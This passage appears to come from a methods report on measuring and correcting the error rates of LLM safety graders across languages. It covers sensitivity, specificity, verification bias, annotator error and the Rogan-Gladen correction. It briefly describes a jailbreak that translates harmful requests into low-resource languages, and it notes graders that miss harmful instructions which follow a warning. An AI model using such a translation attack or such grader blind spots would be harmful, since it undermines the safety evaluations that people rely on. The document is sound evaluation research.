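A better test would compare the grader's jailbroken rate with the human one for the same responses. Akinode and colleagues publish the grader's rates only for the benchmark's full prompt sets (two of 100 prompts and one of 343), so only a rough comparison is possible. The next table averages over the four models that have both grader and human rates (GPT-4o, GPT-5.2, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-3.2). The last column gives the lowest and highest of the three prompt sets' averages.

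| Language | Human jailbroken rate, 50 prompts | GPT-4.1 jailbroken rate, full prompt sets |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 50% | 16–22% |
| Chichewa | 48% | 17–24% |
| Yoruba | 35% | 22–29% |
| Swahili | 32% | 12–23% |
| Igbo | 27% | 19–25% |
| Amharic | 25% | 15–25% |

The human rate exceeds the highest grader rate by about 25 points or more in Hausa and Chichewa, by 6 to 8 in Yoruba and Swahili, and by 2 or less in Igbo and Amharic. The 50 prompts may be harder than the rest, but that doesn't readily explain this variation, because the same prompts went into every language and harder ones should have raised the human rate in all six. GPT-4.1 may miss more harmful answers in Hausa and Chichewa, or the annotators for those languages, a different three people in each, may have applied the "jailbroken" label more broadly.

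Grader error is unlikely to account for the whole difference. GPT-4.1 disagreed with the annotators in about 31% of Hausa cases, so its errors could produce a shortfall of 28 points only if nearly all the disagreements were misses. Still, conclusions about Hausa depend on which labels are used. Akinode and colleagues use the grader's figures and describe models as performing comparably well in Hausa and Swahili. In the human labels for all five models, however, Hausa has the highest jailbroken rate of the six languages, at 47.6% compared with 29.2% in Swahili. Hausa also has the second-highest agreement between GPT-4.1 and the annotators, so the agreement rate did not reveal a problem there.

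### Why an agreement rate cannot be put into a correction

Agreement combines sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how common unsafe responses are:

agreement = θ·Se + (1 − θ)·Sp

Many pairs of sensitivity and specificity give the same overall error rate. Suppose annotators call 200 of a model's 1,000 responses unsafe, a true rate of 20%. Two graders each make 100 errors. The first misses 100 unsafe responses and flags no safe ones, while the second catches all 200 unsafe responses but wrongly flags 100 safe ones.

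| | Grader that misses | Grader that over-flags |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Unsafe responses caught, of 200 | 100 | 200 |
| False alarms, of 800 safe responses | 0 | 100 |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 100% |
| Specificity | 100% | 87.5% |
| Apparent rate | 10% | 30% |

Both graders agree with people on 90% of responses, but one estimates the unsafe-response rate at half its true value and the other at one and a half times its true value.

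Agreement alone isn't enough to correct an apparent rate, because it doesn't show whether the rate is too high or too low. If the apparent rate is 10% and agreement on the same responses is 90%, the true rate could be anywhere from 0%, if all the errors are false alarms, to 20%, if they are all misses.

The same grader's agreement with people also changes with the true unsafe rate. If only 5% of responses were unsafe, the grader that misses half of them would agree with people on 97.5% of responses, and the grader that over-flags would agree on 88.1%. So an agreement rate measured in one language, or on a validation sample with extra unsafe responses added, doesn't apply to a language with a different unsafe rate.

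Many studies report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance, with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Kappa has the same weakness. In the example, it is 0.62 for the grader that misses unsafe responses and 0.74 for the one that over-flags. Researchers would usually call both values substantial agreement, although the first grader misses half of all unsafe responses.

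The remedy is to publish, for each language, how many unsafe responses the grader caught and missed, and how many safe responses it passed and wrongly flagged. Readers can calculate sensitivity, specificity and agreement from these four counts, but they can't recover the counts from agreement alone. Akinode and colleagues have released their human judgments, so comparing them with a grader's labels for the same responses would give the missing counts for six languages.

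### Measuring misses and false alarms separately

*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, October 2026) tests five open moderation systems, ranging from a keyword list to two current multilingual guard models, in eleven languages. It reports two kinds of error separately: flagging harmless messages and passing hateful ones. The test messages come from public collections that match hateful sentences with harmless ones containing the same words. For example, a slur appears once as an attack and once in a sentence by someone proud of the label. A system that reacts only to vocabulary will either flag both or pass both.

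In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was less accurate than an individual native speaker judging the same messages, with accuracy averaged over harmful and harmless messages. More capable systems separated harmful from harmless messages better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served languages grew with capability.

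One of the five systems had both its highest false-positive rate and its highest miss rate in the same language, so a grader can't always be described as simply strict or lenient in a given language. Sabadin and colleagues also found that if a study reports only false positives, a language that a system handles very badly can look the most fairly treated. A system that recognises nothing in a language, and so flags nothing, has a specificity of 100% there but a Youden's J of 0.

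These error rates can't be used to correct an unsafe-response rate because they come from messages that people might post, not from model responses. Such messages don't include refusals that repeat the harmful request, confused answers, or warnings followed by instructions, which the human checks above suggest cause many of a grader's mistakes. But guard models are also used as graders, and the study shows that their misses and false alarms can both vary widely between languages.

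### Evidence that graders hold up across languages

Other studies have looked for language-dependent grader errors and found little sign of them. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to grade 1.9 million responses in ten languages from 61 model configurations (models combined with different sampling settings). Two of the researchers labelled 300 responses and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93.2% and 96.6% of them when the labels were reduced to safe and unsafe. On a further 9,450 responses, GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed well (three-grader kappa of 0.75).

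English had the highest unsafe rate of the ten languages, which is also not what one would expect from a grader that over-flags unfamiliar languages. Of the 61 configurations, 22 were least safe in English. xAI's Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

The grader could in principle produce that difference by missing unsafe responses in Bengali. If the true rates were equal and it made no other errors, it would have to catch only about 56% of unsafe Bengali responses. Zhang and colleagues checked for this kind of error by reading 300 prompt-response pairs from the configurations that were least safe in English. The English responses were detailed and compliant, while those in low-resource languages were brief refusals. A brief refusal is easy to recognise even through machine translation, so this is fairly strong evidence that the reversal is real.

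The general check of the grader is weaker. It covered 300 responses in ten languages, or 30 per language, and native speakers read only the Chinese, Thai and Bengali ones. For the other non-English languages, the evaluators relied on Google Translate. If a grader is right on 29 of 30 responses, the 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 83% to 99%. An interval that wide could hide differences in grader accuracy between languages that are large enough to create many published gaps.

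Zhang and colleagues also used a statistical model to separate four reasons for unsafe answers: the tested model's general safety, the prompt's difficulty in English, the language's overall difficulty, and an extra difficulty specific to that prompt in that language. The last of these correlated only weakly with disagreement between graders, so hard-to-grade responses explain little of this extra difficulty. But the weak correlation is little evidence against a grader error that affects a whole language. If a grader had a higher false-alarm rate on all Swahili responses, the statistical model would mostly count the error as part of Swahili's overall difficulty.

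The joint exercise also offers some evidence, based on human labels, that models really do behave differently across languages. Annotators sometimes accepted a response in one language but rejected its English counterpart, or the reverse. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of these mismatches to real differences in content rather than to the annotators' subjectivity.

### What a second grader or back-translation can rule out

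Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, tested a language gap by changing how they graded it. They gave harmless prompts that look dangerous to four safety-trained models and to modified versions whose refusal mechanism they had disabled. The "safety cost" in a language is how often GPT-5-mini finds the modified version's answer more helpful. For two of the four models, this rate was clearly higher outside English.

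They then had GPT-5.2 regrade part of the data. The gap from English shrank from 12.7 to 10.5 points for Korean, from 9.6 to 7.9 for Thai and from 4.2 to 4.0 for Chinese. They also translated the Chinese, Korean and Thai responses back into English and ran the original grader again on 2,700 comparisons. The safety-trained models' average win rate fell only from 58.7% to 58.1%, and the largest change for any language was 1.6 points. One native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese agreed with the grader to a similar degree, with kappas between 0.63 and 0.66.

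A safety benchmark could use the same methods, although these checks covered helpfulness grades and so don't validate any grader of unsafe responses. If a gap remains after back-translation, the grader's poor reading of the original language is unlikely to be the cause. If the gap also appears with a second grader, it is probably not specific to the first. Both checks cost little compared with hiring annotators in every language.

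Neither check can remove an error that occurs under both conditions. For example, a grader might pass harmful instructions whenever they follow a warning. If the tested model gives more such answers in Malay than in English, the grader will miss more in Malay, and it will still miss them after translation because the warning remains. Another grader with the same weakness will also miss them. Graders trained on similar, mostly English data and given the same written instructions could easily share such weaknesses.

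In the earlier example of a created gap, languages A and B are equally safe, but the grader's specificity is lower in B. A second grader with the same error rates would also report 6.4% and 14.0%, reproducing the false gap even if it made its mistakes on different responses. If the two graders' errors were independent, they would agree on about 95% of responses in A and 82% in B, and a careful reader might notice the drop. If they made identical mistakes, they would agree on every response in both languages, so comparing their labels would not reveal the problem.

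A second grader therefore gives more reassurance the more it differs from the first. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 are both OpenAI models, while *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared three graders that work in very different ways. A keyword rule counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a successful attack. A trained classifier gives each response a risk score. The language model Qwen3-30B checks whether the response refuses and how specific and convincing it is.

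One attack translated 50 harmful English requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, then translated the responses back into English. Its success rate on Llama 2, an older Meta model, was 92% according to the keyword rule, 50% according to the classifier and 2% according to Qwen3-30B. Without any attack, the rate was 0% according to all three graders. The apparent effect of switching to low-resource languages therefore ranged from 2 to 92 percentage points depending on the grader, even with back-translation.

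These rates combine results from four languages, so each request had four chances to succeed. Under the keyword rule, a refusal phrase in one of the four responses did not prevent the request from counting as a success. Combining languages this way magnifies false alarms. If a grader wrongly flagged 10% of safe responses and its errors were independent, it would wrongly count about 34% of requests with four safe responses as successes.

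Nguyen and colleagues had no human reference labels, so they couldn't calculate any grader's sensitivity or specificity, and Qwen3-30B may have missed some harmful answers. They did read the 50 final responses that their selection procedure chose for another model, Vicuna. In 31 of them, Vicuna translated the request back into English instead of answering it. The classifier counted 40 of the 50 as successful attacks, so at least 21 of those 40 were translations of the request.

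## Collecting human labels to measure the grader in each language

To measure a grader's sensitivity and specificity in a language, an evaluator needs a validation sample in that language. The results depend on how the annotators define "unsafe", what they can see while they work, and how the evaluator picks the responses. If any of these differs between languages, the difference can look like grader error.

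### Fixing one definition of unsafe

The grader and the annotators in every language need the same definition of an unsafe response. *IndicSafe* gave its annotators guidelines that mirror GPT-4o's grading instructions, which makes the two sets of labels comparable. But those instructions also count factually incorrect responses as unsafe. Models tend to make more factual mistakes in languages they handle poorly, so a gap between languages under this definition could partly reflect those mistakes. An evaluator who wants to measure how often models help with harmful requests should leave factual accuracy out of the definition.

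Even a shared definition can give different results under different laws. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), the institutes' full report on their tests in ten languages, describes a Cantonese prompt about copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The annotators were judging responses for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where that copyright expired in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested anything illegal. Evaluators can avoid this problem by naming one jurisdiction for all languages or dropping prompts that depend on local law.

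### Incoherent, off-topic and mixed-language responses

Some responses are too incoherent to label safe or unsafe. The institutes found more gibberish in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili than in other languages, and mixed-language responses in every language except English and French. One Telugu response to a question about a man's family drifted into English and discussed where the actress Reese Witherspoon was born. The institutes added a "not applicable" label for such cases during the exercise.

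Suppose a model gives 50 unsafe responses per 1,000 in both language A and language B, but 300 of its other responses in B are incoherent. The unsafe rate in B then depends on how the evaluator counts those 300.

| Treatment of incoherent responses | Rate in A | Rate in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as safe | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0 |
| Leave out | 5.0% | 7.1% (50 of 700) | +2.1 points |
| Count as unsafe | 5.0% | 35.0% | +30 points |

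The unsafe-response rate measures how often a prompt produces a harmful answer if incoherent responses count as safe, and how often the model's intelligible answers are harmful if incoherent responses are left out. Both choices are reasonable, but the first makes a model look safer when it fails to understand the language, and its unsafe rate could rise as its language skills improve. Counting incoherent responses as unsafe combines harmful answers and language failures in one rate.

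In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested six models in ten languages and had GPT-4o label responses safe, unsafe or invalid. They say they discard invalid responses when reporting unsafe rates. However, every rate they report for their 200 HarmBench prompts is a multiple of 0.5%, as expected if they divided by all 200 responses. They therefore seem to have counted invalid responses as not unsafe. When they trained a classifier to detect unsafe responses, they counted invalid ones as unsafe.

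The simplest solution is to give annotators a third label and publish its count in each language, so that readers can calculate either rate. In *IndicSafe*, 12.4% of all responses were labelled ambiguous, a category that includes nonsensical answers, but for the model Qwen 1.5 in Odia it was 53.8%. The evaluator must apply the chosen rule to both grader and human labels. The rule also affects specificity, which depends on the mix of safe responses.

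### Annotators, hidden verdicts and ties

Native speakers should do the labelling. If none are available for a language, researchers should not assume the grader is accurate there because it is accurate in other languages. Atil and colleagues had no Swahili annotator, yet some of their largest gaps are in Swahili. On plain HarmBench prompts, the unsafe-response rate for Qwen2.5-14B was 2% in English and 39.5% in Swahili.

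Annotators should also label each response before seeing the grader's verdict. The joint exercise's sample annotation sheet shows the verdict and the grader's written reasons just before the column for the human label. Vij and colleagues recommend blind testing in future. *IndicSafe*'s spreadsheet left out the verdict but named the tested model, which could also influence an annotator.

In the example where grader errors create a gap, the grader raises 95 false alarms and misses 5 unsafe responses for every 1,000 responses in language B. Suppose annotators see the grader's verdicts and defer to them in half the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. The measured specificity rises from 90% to about 95%, the measured sensitivity from 90% to 97%, and the human unsafe rate from 5% to 9.5%. The grader then appears more accurate than it is, and the human labels also show much of the false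 gap between languages.

The evaluator also needs a rule for ties. If two annotators agree that 4% of responses are unsafe in each language, they might still disagree on another 2% in language A and 8% in language B. Counting those disagreements as unsafe gives rates of 6% and 12%, while counting them as safe gives 4% in both. *IndicSafe* told annotators to choose "unsafe" if a response felt 60/40 unsafe, but also to choose "ambiguous" if they were unsure. If every language has a third annotator to break ties, the rule doesn't favor either label.

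### Three ways to draw the sample

The evaluator can sample responses at random from the benchmark, sample flagged and unflagged responses separately, or use an existing set with many unsafe responses. Each design directly measures different quantities.

| Sampling design | Measured directly | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the evaluated responses | True rate, sensitivity and specificity | Nothing |
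| Separate random samples of flagged and unflagged responses | Share of each group that is truly unsafe | The size of each group, to calculate the true rate, sensitivity and specificity |
| Existing set rich in unsafe responses | Sensitivity and specificity on that set | Evidence that these carry over to the benchmark, and the apparent rate, to calculate the true rate |

A random sample is the easiest to analyse, but it contains few unsafe responses. At a true rate of 5%, a sample of 200 would include about 10 unsafe responses and 190 safe ones, so it would measure specificity much more precisely than sensitivity.

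Sampling by verdict lets the evaluator spend more labels on flagged responses, where most of the unsafe ones are. It directly measures the share of flagged responses that are unsafe and the share of unflagged responses that are safe, which epidemiologists call predictive values. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* (de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues, 2011) explains that estimates of these values are unbiased if selection depends only on the test result. Estimating sensitivity and specificity requires a further calculation.

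An existing labelled set can supply plenty of unsafe responses without extra labelling. Its share of unsafe responses depends on how the set was assembled, so that share alone cannot be used to estimate the benchmark's true rate. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a textbook chapter on medical tests, warns that sampling people with and without a disease separately tends to select unusually clear-cut cases. Similarly, a set of one-line refusals and blatant bomb-making instructions would make a grader look more accurate than it is on responses that give a warning and then partial help.

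### Verification bias and how to remove it

Sampling by verdict biases the estimates of the grader's error rates if the evaluator treats the labels as a random sample. Epidemiologists call this verification bias. It arises in medicine because doctors order definitive tests, such as biopsies, mainly for people who screen positive.

In language B, for example, the grader flags 140 of 1,000 responses. Its true sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. Annotators label all 140 flagged responses and a random fifth of the other 860. The table shows the expected results.

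| | Flagged by grader | Passed by grader |
|---|---|---|
| All responses | 140 | 860 |
| Labelled responses | 140 | 172 |
| Labelled unsafe | 45 | 1 |
| Labelled safe | 95 | 171 |
| Weight | 1 | 5 |
| Unsafe, weighted | 45 | 5 |
| Safe, weighted | 95 | 855 |

Without weights, sensitivity appears to be 45/46, or 98%, and specificity 171/266, or 64%. The sensitivity estimate is too high because the sample leaves out most of the unsafe responses the grader missed. The specificity estimate is too low because the sample includes every false alarm but only a fifth of the safe responses the grader passed.

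To repair this, give each labelled response a weight equal to one divided by its probability of selection. Every flagged response had a probability of 1, so its weight is 1. Every passed response had a probability of 1/5, so its weight is 5. Write w_F and w_P for these weights, U_F and U_P for the numbers of unsafe responses found among the flagged and passed ones, and S_F and S_P for the numbers of safe ones. Then

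Se = w_F·U_F / (w_F·U_F + w_P·U_P)

Sp = w_P·S_P / (w_P·S_P + w_F·S_F)

In language B, sensitivity is 45/50 and specificity is 855/950, both 90%. The weighted counts also give the true rate of unsafe responses, which is 50/1,000, or 5%.

Arifin and Yusof (2022) give this weighted form in *Partial Verification Bias Correction Using Inverse Probability Bootstrap Sampling*, along with an older form by Begg and Greenes that multiplies each predictive value by the share of people with that test result. The two forms give the same answer if selection depends only on the verdict.

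The unweighted figures would also exaggerate the difference between languages. With the same sampling plan in language A, the unweighted specificity would be about 91% instead of 98%. A's specificity would then appear to be 26 points higher than B's, when it is really 8 points higher.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show how misleading uncorrected figures can be. In their hypothetical cancer-screening programme, 75 of 100 people with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with 40 of 400 people with normal scans. Among those biopsied, the scan's sensitivity was 91% and its specificity 58%. After correction, sensitivity was 57% and specificity 91%, so the scan was better at identifying healthy people than at finding cancer, the reverse of what the uncorrected figures suggested.

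The bias runs the other way if the sample contains too many passed responses. *Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models carry out harmful workplace requests by calling software tools. The grader, OpenAI's o4-mini, called 94.8% of 16,822 tool-calling responses harmful. One Portuguese-speaking author labelled 83 responses selected by the grader's label, only 45 of which the grader had called harmful. In this sample, the grader's specificity was 84% and its sensitivity was 95%. Weighting the published counts to match the full set lowers specificity to about 29% and raises sensitivity to nearly 100%.

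Bonás and colleagues report the weighted harmful share as 82.5%, with a 95% interval from 69% to 93%. The interval is wide because a few disagreements carry very large weights, some standing for about 600 responses each. Bonás and colleagues also warn that the calculation assumes Portuguese error rates apply to the benchmark's other languages. They have no human labels for Hindi, although one of their main findings is a gap between Hindi and English.

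### What the weights cannot fix

The weights work only if selection is random among responses with the same verdict, which Arifin and Yusof call the missing-at-random assumption. Choosing responses that look interesting would violate this assumption. Letting annotators skip upsetting responses, as *IndicSafe* reasonably did, could also violate it if the skipped responses are more often unsafe. Evaluators can't tell from the labelled data alone whether the assumption holds, as de Groot and colleagues point out, so they should record skipped responses and try to have someone else label them.

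Weights also magnify chance variation. In language B, a random fifth of the passed responses contains one of the five missed unsafe responses on average, but about a third of such samples would contain none. The table shows how the estimate changes with the number of missed unsafe responses in the sample.

| Missed unsafe responses in sample | Estimated sensitivity | Estimated specificity | Estimated true rate |
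|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90.1% | 4.5% |
| 1 | 90% | 90.0% | 5.0% |
| 2 | 82% | 89.9% | 5.5% |
| 3 | 75% | 89.9% | 6.0% |

Sensitivity varies widely, while specificity barely changes and the true rate changes by half a point at a time. So this design can be useful for estimating a low unsafe rate even when it measures sensitivity poorly. Cronin and Vickers describe a study that tested for human papillomavirus to detect cervical cancer and reported 100% sensitivity after correction. No participant with a negative test had a positive colposcopy, the definitive examination, but one such case would have lowered the figure to 70%. An evaluator who reports 100% sensitivity should therefore also report how many passed responses the annotators read.

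### Mistakes in the human labels

Human labels contain errors too, and agreement between annotators gives some idea of how many. Krippendorff's alpha compares the disagreement between annotators with the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement. Atil and colleagues sampled 100 responses per language and reported an alpha of 0.86 in English, 0.82 in Spanish and 0.76 in Chinese. In the other six languages, alpha ranged from 0.70 in Bengali to 0.72 in German, Korean and Telugu.

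If half of the sampled responses were unsafe and two annotators made independent errors at equal rates, an alpha of 0.86 would mean that each was wrong about 4% of the time, and an alpha of 0.70 about 8%. It's unclear how many people labelled each response. The study's acknowledgements list seven annotators for work in nine languages, so some of the scores may measure agreement between one person and GPT-4o rather than between two people.

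*IndicSafe* reports a larger audit, in which eighteen bilingual annotators labelled 3,000 responses, about 250 in each of twelve languages, and a senior reviewer settled the final labels. Cohen's kappa between the grader and the human labels ranged from 0.57 in Nepali to 0.69 in Hindi. Kappa between the annotators was 0.67 on a subset, so some of the disagreement with the grader probably comes from human inconsistency.

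A separate check of 400 *IndicSafe* responses found that the grader missed 33 unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 15 safe ones. Calculating sensitivity and specificity also requires the total number of truly unsafe responses. If the grader flagged 18.7% of the 400, as it did in the full benchmark, its sensitivity was about 64% and its specificity about 95%.

Comparing the annotators' labels with those a careful panel would settle on shows the effect of annotator errors. The next table uses the grader in language A, with 50 unsafe responses per 1,000, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%.

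| Annotators' errors | Human unsafe rate | Measured sensitivity | Measured specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 90% | 98.0% |
| Miss 40% of unsafe responses, independently of the grader | 3.0% | 90% | 96.2% |
| Call 4% of safe responses unsafe, independently of the grader | 8.8% | 52% | 98.0% |
| Repeat 10 of the grader's 19 false alarms | 6.0% | 92% | 99.0% |

When annotators miss unsafe responses that the grader correctly flags, those flags count as false alarms and specificity looks too low. When annotators wrongly call safe responses unsafe, the grader appears to miss them and sensitivity looks too low. But when annotators make the same mistakes as the grader, the grader looks better than it is. In a paper on measuring observer error, Walter and Irwig warn that treating even a senior clinician as error-free biases the estimated error rates of everyone else. Treating a senior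 reviewer of model responses as error-free would cause the same problem.

Differences in how annotators label each language can create a false gap in unsafe-response rates, as may have happened with Hausa in *TukaBench*. Suppose languages A and B both have a true rate of 5%, and the annotators in A make no mistakes but those in B label 4% of safe responses unsafe. The human-labeled rates are then 5.0% and 8.8%. Correcting the grader cannot remove this gap, because the correction treats the human labels as the truth.

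One way to check whether the labelling teams apply the same standards is to translate a common set of responses into every language and have each team label it. If the Bengali team calls far more of them unsafe than the English team does, the two teams' standards probably differ, unless the translation changed the content. Researchers can then discuss the disagreements with the teams and revise the guidelines before the main labelling begins.

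### Estimating error rates without trusted labels

Latent-class models are meant to estimate error rates without treating any set of labels as the truth. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, showed how to do this with two imperfect tests in two populations. Everyone takes both tests, which gives four possible combinations of results in each population. Once the total is known, only three of the four counts are free to vary, so two populations provide six numbers to estimate six unknowns: each test's sensitivity and specificity, and the disease rate in each population.

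The method works only if the disease rates differ between the populations, each test has the same error rates in both, and the two tests' errors are independent among people with the same disease status. Hui and Walter applied it to two skin tests for tuberculosis in a school district and a sanatorium. They estimated disease rates of 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% in the sanatorium, and miss rates of 3.4% and 3.1% for the two tests. An earlier study of patients with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis found similar miss rates of 3.0% and 3.3%.

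The two populations cannot be two languages, because the method assumes that the grader's error rates are the same in both populations. Plain and jailbreaking prompts within one language would have different unsafe rates, but the grader's error rates probably differ between them too. With three graders, one population is enough, because there are seven free counts and seven unknowns. An evaluator could then analyse each language separately, but would still have to assume that the graders' errors are independent.

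That assumption is doubtful for language-model graders. Hui and Walter considered it reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test, but these graders read the same text and often learn from similar data. In *Lumen-bench*, three graders from different companies agreed with each other on 95% to 98% of responses when the labels were reduced to harmful and not harmful. But o4-mini disagreed with the Portuguese annotator on an estimated 13% of responses, based on the weighted human labels. This is consistent with shared errors, though the 13% estimate rests on one person's 83 labels.

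If three graders all made the same mistakes in language B, they would flag the same 140 responses. A latent-class model would then estimate that all three were perfectly accurate and that the unsafe-response rate was 14% instead of the correct 5%. Using human labels as one of the tests is more promising, but people and graders can still mislabel the same ambiguous responses.

### Signs of a bad validation sample

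A sample with very few unsafe responses gives a poor estimate of sensitivity. If 1% of responses are unsafe, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. Atil and colleagues drew their 100 responses from both plain and jailbreaking prompts, which should supply more unsafe cases. But agreement on that mixture may not reflect how well GPT-4o grades answers to plain prompts, where most models had much lower unsafe rates.

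Reusing labels from another model's responses is also risky, because models refuse, hedge and ramble in different ways. Atil and colleagues trained small classifiers on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to plain prompts, using GPT-4o's labels. About 85% of the best classifiers' flags were correct on other answers from the same model, but only about 54% were correct on other models' answers, where the classifiers still caught about 90% of the responses labelled unsafe or invalid. Part of the drop may reflect the other models' lower average unsafe rate, but an evaluator should not assume that specificity stays the same across models.

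Annotators and the grader should read the original response, not a translation, because translation can tidy up mixed or incoherent language and soften or sharpen a harmful passage. In preliminary experiments, Atil and colleagues found that GPT-4o graded more accurately without translating responses into English. It's also worth checking that the prompts are in the intended language, because Bonás and colleagues found ten stored cases labelled Hindi or Mandarin whose underlying request was in English.

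Finally, the grader may have changed since the validation. A new model version, or new wording in its instructions, can change its sensitivity and specificity more in one language than in another. The human labels remain usable if the responses and the definition of unsafe are the same, so the evaluator can run the new grader on the old sample and compare the results. If the sample was drawn according to the old grader's verdicts, the weights must come from that original draw, even where the new grader gives a different verdict.

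## Correcting one language's rate with the Rogan-Gladen estimator

The Rogan-Gladen estimator combines the apparent rate from the benchmark run with the grader's sensitivity and specificity, measured on a validation sample in the same language.

### Solving for the true rate

The apparent rate is p = (1 − Sp) + J·θ. Subtracting the false-alarm rate, 1 − Sp, leaves p + Sp − 1 = J·θ. Dividing by J, which is Se + Sp − 1, gives the true rate:

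θ = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose annotators label 250 validation responses in each of languages A and B, separate from the 1,000 in the benchmark run, and judge 200 safe and 50 unsafe in each language. The evaluator deliberately included extra unsafe responses, so the 20% unsafe share in the validation set is not an estimate of the benchmark's unsafe rate.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
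| Flagged in the benchmark run | 64 of 1,000 (6.4%) | 140 of 1,000 (14.0%) |
| Unsafe validation responses caught | 45 of 50 (90%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Safe validation responses passed | 196 of 200 (98%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Youden's J | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Apparent rate minus false-alarm rate | 4.4% | 4.0% |
| **Corrected rate** | **5.0%** | **5.0%** |

The subtraction removes slightly too much. Only safe responses can produce false alarms, so false alarms make up 9.5% of all responses in B, not 10%. Dividing by J instead of by the sensitivity corrects for this.

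The correction requires J to be above zero and treats the human labels as the truth. It also assumes that the grader has the same sensitivity and specificity on the validation responses as on the benchmark responses, though the share of unsafe responses may differ between the two sets. This assumption can fail if the validation prompts differ in kind from the benchmark prompts. When errors depend on some other feature, such as response length, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the error rates separately for short and long responses, correcting each group, and averaging the results. A safety evaluator could do the same for plain and jailbreaking prompts, but each group would need its own validation responses.

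### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The corrected rate has sampling error from three sources: the benchmark responses, the safe validation responses and the unsafe validation responses. Lee and colleagues combine these errors with the delta method, which treats the correction formula as linear near the estimate. An error in one input then changes the corrected rate by that error times the formula's derivative with respect to that input.

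| Input | Slope | Slope in B |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent rate | 1 / J | 1.25 |
| Specificity | (1 − θ) / J | 1.19 |
| Sensitivity | −θ / J | −0.06 |

In language B, overestimating specificity by one percentage point raises the corrected rate by about 1.2 points. Overestimating sensitivity by one point lowers it by only 0.06 points, because so few responses are unsafe.

If the three errors are independent, the variance of the corrected rate is the sum of each input's variance times its squared slope. Each input is a proportion, so its variance is the proportion times one minus itself, divided by the sample size. With n benchmark responses, m0 safe validation responses and m1 unsafe ones, this gives

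Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m0 + θ²·Se(1 − Se)/m1] / J²

The next table evaluates the formula for both languages, with the variances in units of 0.0001.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark term | 0.60 (39%) | 1.20 (23%) |
| Specificity term | 0.88 (58%) | 4.06 (76%) |
| Sensitivity term | 0.05 (3%) | 0.05 (1%) |
| Sum | 1.53 | 5.31 |
| Sum divided by J² | 1.97 | 8.30 |
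| **Standard error** | **1.4 points** | **2.9 points** |

The specificity term is the largest in both languages, and in B it accounts for three quarters of the variance. Grading ten times as many responses in B would therefore reduce the standard error only from 2.9 to 2.6 points, while doubling the number of safe validation responses would reduce it to 2.3.

Medical surveys have the same problem when a disease is rare. *Standardization of ELISA protocols for serosurveys of the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* simulated surveys of 10,000 people with an antibody test, at true prevalences of 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The intervals narrowed as the number of known negative samples used to estimate specificity rose from 100 to 300 and then 1,000. Using more than 100 known positive samples made very little difference.

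The variance formula assumes that the validation responses are separate from the benchmark responses and that every response is an independent draw. It doesn't apply unchanged to weighted samples chosen by the grader's verdict, or to several responses to the same prompt. An evaluator can instead use the bootstrap, as Fiedler does. The evaluator resamples the benchmark and validation data with replacement many times, in the same way they were originally drawn, and recalculates the corrected rate each time. The middle 95% of these rates form the interval.

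### The Lang-Reiczigel interval

The simplest 95% interval is the corrected rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It runs from 2.2% to 7.8% in A and from −0.6% to 10.6% in B. Treating the measured sensitivity and specificity as exact would narrow the interval in B to 2.3% to 7.7%, less than half its width.

*Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* (Flor, Weiß and colleagues, 2020) tested both kinds of interval on about a million simulated data sets. Both contained the true prevalence much less than 95% of the time. A Bayesian interval and one that Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel published in 2014 came close to 95%.

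Lee and colleagues use the Lang-Reiczigel interval for language-model graders. Its main idea is to add a few invented observations to each sample before calculating anything. For language B, the steps are:

1. Add 1.92 flagged and 1.92 unflagged responses to the benchmark counts (1.92 is half of 1.96²). The apparent rate becomes 141.92 / 1,003.84, or 14.14%.
2. Add one correct and one incorrect verdict to each group of validation responses. Specificity becomes 181/202, or 89.60%, and sensitivity becomes 46/52, or 88.46%.
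3. Apply the correction to these adjusted values. J is 0.781 and the corrected rate is 4.79%.
4. Put the adjusted values and sample sizes into the variance formula. The standard error is 2.99 points.
5. Shift the centre of the interval by 2 × 1.96² × [θ·Se(1 − Se)/m1 − (1 − θ)·Sp(1 − Sp)/m0], again with the adjusted values. The shift is −0.27 points, so the centre is 4.53%.
6. Add and subtract 1.96 standard errors, which gives −1.3% to 10.4%, and replace the negative limit with zero.

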